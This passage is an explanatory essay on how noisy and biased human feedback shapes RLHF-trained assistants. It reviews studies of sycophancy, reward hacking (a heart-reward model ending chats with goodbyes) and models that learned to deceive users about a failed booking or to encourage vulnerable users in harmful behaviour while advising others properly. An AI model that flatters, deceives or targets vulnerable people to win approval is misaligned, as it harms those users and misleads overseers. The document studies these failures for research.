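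An error rate of 20% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer differed from a person's usual choice 20% of the time, we would expect the same 68%, because two answers match when both are usual (0.8 × 0.8) or both are unusual (0.2 × 0.2). People repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones, much as people in the kidney studies were least consistent when the choice was close. The sample was small, and some people may have changed their answer to a tie rather than to the other reply.

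Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The predicted learning trend still appeared, though the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to become clear when the data are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on a standard test, close to its score without noise. Fewer than 25% of that model's labels were wrong, since some random labels are correct by chance. A model trained only on random labels scored 0.532, about the same as guessing.

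### Choices that people don't recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly labellers hold the preferences they report. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI replies, picked the better reply in each pair and explained their choice on the next page. That page usually repeated the chosen reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," but in four of each person's trials, a fifth of the total, it secretly showed the rejected reply instead.

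People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants had chosen a reply about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the reply they had rejected, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

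This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the replies and the dataset records the original choice. Someone can choose for a good reason and still fail to recognise the text a moment later, when the other reply is no longer on the screen. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, and some gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is more direct evidence of weak labels.

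The missed swaps are a bigger problem for the kidney researchers' proposal to ask people for their reasons. If people readily give reasons for a choice they didn't make, the reasons they give for their actual choices may reveal little about why they made them.

Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons. The average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a network with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. For comparison, the gap for an 80% preference should halve at an error rate of about 22%.

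The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly changed much less, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. This fits the arithmetic, since random errors shrink gaps without reversing the order. Developers who check only this measure could therefore overlook a good deal of noise.

The damage became clear when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. But the faulty model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so the problem couldn't be detected from those scores.

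Errors in close calls did the most harm. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers this important because people are least consistent about close calls. But undecided people would get only about half of their close calls wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them and so taught the network the opposite of the original labels. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary indecision.

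AI judges don't clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had picked the reply they had actually rejected, and nine of them accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then pressed it to switch, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

### Biases that raters share

Suppose the woman writes that she is sure her letter is routine, though the letter says that the first scan showed something suspicious. A correct reply points out the suspicious finding, while a flattering reply agrees with her and praises her good sense. The correct reply is better by 0.5 on the reward scale, but raters unintentionally give flattery an extra 0.8. The learned reward is therefore higher for the flattering reply, by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

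With a gap of 0.3, raters pick the flattering reply 57% of the time. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand would make the estimate of that figure more precise, but would not bring it closer to what the raters would choose without the bias.

Training then amplifies the error. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, the odds of flattery after training are exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20 to 1. A small majority among the raters thus produces an assistant that flatters 95% of the time. The table compares this result with the same training on accurate labels and on noisy ones.

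| What the reward model learned from | Gap in favour of the correct reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judgements | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Accurate judgements, 20% of labels reversed | 0.30 | 5% |
| Judgements with a bonus of 0.8 for flattery | −0.30 | 95% |

Length is another likely source of bias. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that labellers as a group favour longer replies. In Wu's experiment, random errors in the labels also made reward models favour longer replies, even though the errors favoured neither reply in a pair. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were reversed, which left the labels with no information about quality.

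A preference for confident replies could arise in a similar way. A labeller who can't check a medical claim has to rely on other clues, such as how certain the reply sounds. If labellers often pick the more certain-sounding reply when they don't know the answer, the reward model will learn to reward certainty, even in replies that should express doubt. The strength of this bias probably depends on how much labellers know and whether they have time to look things up.

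### When training amplifies sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study one form, in which a model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They work out when training on a learned reward makes this more common than in the starting policy.

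In the ideal form of RLHF, training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Shapira and colleagues compare the average of this multiplier for replies that agree with the false belief and replies that correct it. If a is the starting policy's rate of agreement, then

change in the rate of agreement = a × (1 − a) × (average for agreeing replies − average for correcting replies) / Z

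where Z is the average multiplier over all replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing replies have the higher average. In the flattery example, the multipliers are about 20.1 and 1, Z is about 10.5, and the change is about 0.45, which takes the rate from 50% to 95%.

Training adds little sycophancy if the starting policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, because of the factor a × (1 − a). With the same rewards, a policy that starts out agreeing with them 1% of the time would end at 17%, and one that starts at 0.1% would end at 2%.

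When β is high, training changes the policy only slightly, and comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies is enough to predict which kind will become more common. When β is low, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 1. Agreeing replies are worse on average (0.1 against 0.5). If the starting policy agrees half the time, training at β = 1 lowers that rate to about 42%, but training at β = 0.1 raises it to about 94% because the few replies with a reward of 1 become much more likely. Engineers who saw sycophancy fall in a test at high β could therefore see it rise when they trained at a lower β.

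Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If these log-odds average above zero and the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies get a higher reward on average. If the choices don't fit the model, the average log-odds must be large enough to outweigh the resulting errors.

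Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. If they prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs and 5% of the time in the tenth, the log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction.

The bias also depends on what each user believes. Raters might favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user exaggerates a policy's benefits or its drawbacks. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue would therefore not remove this bias.

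Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also label the replies. If they are right, this would be a particular problem for ratings from ordinary users, who always judge replies to their own messages, and it may be relevant to the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

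To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used reward scores to pick the best of several ordinary replies. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

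The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing is

λ = β × log(average multiplier for agreeing replies / average multiplier for correcting replies)

or zero if this is negative. In the flattery example, λ is 0.1 × log(20.1), or 0.3, which exactly cancels the advantage of flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

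But the penalty only prevents flattery from increasing. The assistant in the example would still flatter half the time, whereas training on the accurate reward would have reduced that to less than 1%. Engineers also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and have a reliable way to detect agreement. If the detector misses agreement that a reply only hints at, the assistant may learn to hint at agreement instead of stating it. The researchers haven't tested their exact correction, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

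### The rater's state of mind

A shared bias may also come from how labellers feel while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. For example, a labeller who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might pick the more soothing reply to the woman even if it doesn't tell her to keep her appointment. If this happens, the labellers' feelings affect the reward through their explicit ratings, even though no one measures their facial expressions or pulse.

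The size of the effect depends on what share of labels comes from people in this state and how much the state changes their choices. Suppose 20% of labels come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing reply. The overall preference for that reply then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points, from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap changes by 0.12. At β = 0.1, that raises the share of soothing replies from 50% to 77%.

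Labellers who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together. Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as

effective number of labellers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of labellers, n is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation within a team. With 1,000 labellers in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the data are as informative as 48 independent labellers. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure. Checking whether colleagues agree wouldn't reveal it either, since they would be making the same error.

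All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, predictions and an audit plan, but they did not measure labellers' states or how those states affect labels. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it isn't known how many preference labellers work in similar conditions. The evidence that unrelated disgust changes moral verdicts is disputed, which is another reason for caution, though months of distressing work could affect people more than a bitter drink does.

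The most direct test would be to check whether a labeller prefers validating replies more strongly after seeing more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual labellers can run this test. Outsiders can test whether models respond with more validation to messages about trauma or loneliness than to neutral questions, but this would be weaker evidence because a developer might deliberately train an assistant to comfort people in distress.

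### When raters want different things

Many disagreements between labellers involve no error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets that kept each labeller's answer. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the replies in each of 12,000 pairs. Labellers disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

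The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. Some had more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
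|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, such as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disputes about refusals were also common in MultiPref. Categorising the causes of disagreement required some judgement, and the researchers' agreement with each other was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, most of the causes are matters on which reasonable people can differ. Length is both a cause of disagreement and a bias, because labellers can favour long replies on average while many individuals prefer short ones.

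Treating disagreement between raters as noise can override the preferences of a large minority. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the answers is 0.41. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either will end up writing the short answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the long answer will almost never get it, even if every label is accurate.

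A reward model could in principle show that people are divided over two replies by giving them similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps in standard reward models identified the pairs of replies that seriously divided people. When they compared a divisive pair with one that wasn't, the divisive pair had the smaller gap between 40% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training the models on every label instead of the majority's choice didn't help.

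An alternative reward model predicts both the average reward for a reply and how widely people's opinions of it vary. A reply that some people love and others hate can have the same average as a bland one but a larger spread. This model picked out the divisive pair of replies 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's choices as well as the standard models did. Developers could use it to find requests where the assistant should ask what the user wants, though it would miss many of them.

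How much people agree also depends on what researchers ask and how they count the answers. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), their answers matched exactly 44% of the time but were opposite only 10% of the time, because many of the mismatches involved ties. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated specific qualities of emotional-support replies instead of choosing a favourite. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how much it helped the user see the situation differently.

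Narrow questions like these probably reduce both noise and differences of taste. But high agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. If every rater overrates flattering answers by the same amount, they will agree with one another and still all be biased.

### Correcting for random errors

Engineers can change the training loss to allow for noise. *PORT* (2026) describes three approaches: softening the labels so that no single one counts too much, removing suspicious pairs, and giving doubtful pairs less weight. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use a more exact method, which cancels the average effect of randomly reversed labels. They developed it for direct preference optimisation, but it also works for reward models.

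The robust loss combines the ordinary loss for a pair with what that loss would have been if the label were the other way round. If accidents reverse a share ε of the labels, then

robust loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the average contribution of the reversed labels, and the division restores the original scale. For example, suppose A is the true winner, the model gives A a probability of 80%, and ε is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is A and 1.61 if it is B.

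| Label | How often | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 80% | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| B (reversed) | 20% | 1.61 | 2.07 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With the robust loss, the average is 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss would be if every label were correct. Over a large dataset, training therefore has the same target as it would with clean labels. In the earlier noise example, it would recover the reward gap of 1.39 instead of 0.75.

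The correction needs more data, because the robust loss varies more from one label to the next. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the number of labels required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. This factor is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. Engineers also have to know the error rate or estimate it by trying several values.

The method worked well when its assumptions held. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the reviews scored 0.99 for positivity with the robust loss and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. When they trained a reward model first and then a policy, the scores were 0.94 and 0.78 respectively. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that, in a harder test on safety data, this loss and a related one slowed the damage from reversed labels, but performance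 still fell noticeably at the higher error rates.

A bias that raters share breaks the central assumption, because its errors all favour the same kind of reply. Suppose raters have the flattery bias and also reverse 20% of their labels by accident. The accidental reversals shrink the advantage of flattery from 0.30 to 0.18, and an assistant trained at β = 0.1 flatters 86% of the time. The robust loss corrects for these reversals as designed, which restores the advantage to 0.30 and raises the rate of flattery to 95%.

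No other formula could do better with the same labels alone, because raters with different opinions can produce the same labels. Raters who think the correct reply is better by 0.5 but give flattery a bonus of 0.8 make the same choices as raters who sincerely think the flattering reply is better by 0.3.

Experiments with image generators support this. *DeDPO* (2026) trained image generators partly on preference labels from an AI model that made systematic errors. In one comparison, ordinary DPO did better than all three noise-robust alternatives. The paper's own method did better still, because it used a set of human labels to estimate and correct the AI model's bias. Developers who want to correct bias in human ratings would likewise need some labels they trust more, such as verdicts from doctors with time to check each claim.

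They could also ask raters what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better. Cheng (2026) recommends this in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, arguing that comparing replies will always allow raters to mistake agreement for quality, but offers no new experiments. The new question might stop raters from rewarding flattery for its own sake, but a rater who shares the woman's belief that her letter is routine would find nothing wrong with the reply that agrees with her.

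## What systems learn when rewarded for pleasing people

The raters in the flattery example brought the same bias to every reply, but a reply can also change what people believe or feel just before they give feedback on it. A system can therefore raise its reward either by serving people better or by changing how they react. The training algorithm receives only the reply and its reward, so it reinforces both.

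Suppose a man wants to put his retirement savings into a friend's restaurant. Using an app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, he asks an assistant to help him feel confident about it. The assistant might write any of three replies. The last column is calculated from the formula for the ideal policy, with the chance of a thumbs-up as the reward and β set to 0.1.

| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up | Share before training | Share after training |
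|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt warning | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Kind warning, with a safer way to help the friend | 60% | 15% | 18% |
| Encouragement that leaves out the risk | 80% | 5% | 45% |

The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 53% to 65%. A little of the increase is real improvement, because the assistant now gives more of its warnings kindly. Most of it comes from encouraging a man to risk his pension, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

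The man could be sensible and still press thumbs-up, because the encouraging reply omits how often new restaurants fail, and he can't mark it down for leaving out a fact he doesn't know. It may take him a year or two to find out whether the advice was good, and the app will have recorded his feedback long before then.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

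OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

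Changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 1.5 points above the honest one. If only one new signal is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still leads by 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 points. If both are added, with a quarter each, the flattering reply leads by 0.25 points.

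The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. This meant the trial measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, and was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

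By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each chat. On 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had also violated OpenAI's specification for its models, which Fortune quotes: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them".

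The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the faulty version's system prompt, which included an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that OpenAI had changed the model as well as the prompt. OpenAI's account doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the reward.

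OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to what expert testers noticed, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

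In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, though it did not promise to stop using reactions. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the man with the restaurant plan might return every evening for encouragement that does him no good.

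A Wall Street Journal report gives a similar account of how GPT-4o became popular, according to notes by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People involved in the training told the newspaper that the model had learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices scored hardly any higher on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, training on users' choices made the model more likeable but not noticeably more capable.

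### Training on hearts

About a month after OpenAI's rollback, Meta published a more detailed account of a comparable experiment. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using their heart classifier's predictions as a reward.

To stop the model from pursuing hearts above all else, the researchers balanced this reward against two others. One reward model scored helpfulness, using expert annotators' comparisons, and another penalised unsafe replies. They trained three versions, with weights on hearts of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and kept the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

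| Weight on hearts | Replies that earned a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | −16% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16% and the safety score also fell, although the paper's introduction describes the gain in hearts as "maintaining helpfulness and safety". The version with a weight of 0.1 lost much less helpfulness, but its gain in hearts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034).

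The model had learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

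The farewells probably account for little of the gain. If 0.2% of replies with "bye" get a heart, compared with 0.1% of other replies, then raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 0.002 percentage points to the rate of hearts, or 7% of the gain. Tone changed more, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

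A warmer tone may benefit someone who wants company. But Han and colleagues found that their classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The classifier would do little to protect the man with the restaurant plan, since warm encouragement could score well whether or not it was accurate.

The researchers controlled the goodbyes by lowering the weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. Their system used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so a reply to a prompt from the hearts set could score well through warmth alone. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, but a helpfulness model that is itself biased towards agreement would still give some flattery a passing score.

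### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Neither company reported whether its model treated vulnerable people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this in an early controlled experiment, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that simulated users rated best and worst. There were four settings:

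| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To make the user more likely to try it |
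| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well at the start, apart from some of the advice cases and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern occurred in the Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-problem setting with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds implying they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. This happened even when the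 backgrounds never described the vulnerable users as gullible, so other cues were enough.

This follows from the reward. Suppose independent users give honest advice an average score of 0.8 and encouragement 0.2, while vulnerable users give honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. With 2% vulnerable users, the possible policies earn:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.214 |
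| Advise everyone honestly | 0.790 |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 0.802 |

The targeted policy earns the most reward, but its lead over honesty is only 0.012, which is hard to notice in an average across all users. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the total. It also improved scores on the standard tests, so developers could have mistaken the model for a safer one. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the error and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking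 whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The problem wasn't clear from the model's reasoning either. When the researchers let the model write private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

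The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough. They expect paid labellers to be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its reply. But models can still fool labellers. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

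### Later tests

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models predate Llama 3, so this later study doesn't test newer systems. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harmful the models' advice to vulnerable users was than their advice to the others, and compared this gap with model size.

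Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the personal-problem setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap) but more in the other two settings (0.81 for advice on harmful actions and 0.72 for politics). The personal-problem prompts described the model as a kind of therapist and stated the user's vulnerability, whereas in the other settings the model had to infer it from how the user wrote. Based on follow-up tests, the researchers attributed the reversal to features like these. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer to train on user feedback.

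The training method also affects what a model learns. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations in each round and trained the model on the ten best and ten worst. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt. A reply that a model writes 1% of the time has an 80% chance of appearing among 160 conversations but only a 5% chance of appearing among five. Earlier safety training therefore has more influence under the second method, because the model seldom learns from rare harmful replies. In the personal-problem setting, larger models also earned high rewards with safe replies, which shows that pleasing a vulnerable user doesn't always require harming them.

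In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two more recent models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They told the models to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning ones. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text.

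Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. When training included the audience's thoughts, the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But in Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though those posts also won more often. Deception can also increase with almost no gain in approval. After Qwen was trained on winning texts alone, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate against its untrained version rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

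El and Zou also tested some of the results on people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on a real one, at least in sales. The test doesn't show whether misleading claims were the reason, since a clearer description can also sell better.

### Anger and engagement on Twitter

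Social media platforms have trained algorithms on people's reactions for much longer than chatbot developers have. A ranking algorithm can learn which posts provoke a response, but it can't compose flattery because it only chooses among posts that people have already written. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes.

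In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this algorithm's choices with what people said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. They reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

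The algorithm's posts made readers angrier than recent posts did, by 0.27 standard deviations, but readers said they wanted to see them only 0.06 standard deviations more. If the answers follow a bell curve, a post from the algorithm would anger its reader more than a recent post about 58% of the time, and the reader would want it more about 52% of the time. For political posts, the difference in anger was 0.37, and readers wanted the algorithm's choices less than the recent posts, by 0.18. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

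Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, then kept the ten posts with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility between political groups.

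But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer posts came from political opponents. So asking people what they want reduced one problem and may have made another worse. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards opponents, that hostility fell sharply, and the share of posts from the reader's own side didn't rise. That rule reflects a judgement about what is good for public debate rather than the users' preferences. The simulation also chose from only 20 posts per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

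The audit compared feeds at one point in time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing them. For a week in the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter), either moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down or adding more of them. Short surveys in the feed asked people to rate their feelings from 0 to 100, and 1,256 people completed the study. Adding such posts raised anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, and moving them down lowered both by similar amounts.

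This is good evidence that a system can shift people's feelings in either direction by choosing what to show them. But the changes had no significant effect on how often people reposted or liked posts, or on how long they spent on X. An algorithm that maximised engagement might therefore have little direct incentive to promote this kind of hostility, although political posts generally drew more engagement than others.

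### Would involuntary reactions be safer?

If people press feedback buttons for bad reasons, engineers might use facial expressions or brain signals instead. This would solve some problems. A user who clicks a heart to be polite may not smile, and someone who rewards harmful replies to corrupt the training data would find it harder to fake an EEG response.

But a system may still easily provoke a signal that a person would find hard to fake. The man with the restaurant plan will probably relax when he reads that his plan is brave and likely to succeed, and even a perfect decoder would reward that reply, as it would the false reassurance about the scan. The sketching program that learned from people's smiles worked because a system trained on reactions can produce more of them. That was harmless because the sketches were meant to make people smile.

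Involuntary signals also give people less opportunity to object. A user who notices flattery can decide not to press thumbs-up, but can't easily decide not to feel pleased. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that people in focus groups who recognised a chatbot's flattery were still affected by it. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, although their feeds were changing their emotions. Twitter users could say that they didn't want political posts that had made them angry, but a reward based on how strongly they reacted would have missed this objection.

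The choice of which reactions to reward can create further problems. Suppose the man's distress starts at 4 out of 10, and engineers reward every fall in distress but don't penalise rises. A calm, honest conversation that lowers his distress to 2 earns 2 points. A conversation that first frightens him about growing old in poverty, raising his distress to 8, and then soothes him to 2 earns 6. If engineers subtracted the rises, both conversations would earn 2, but false reassurance might take him straight to 1 and earn 3.

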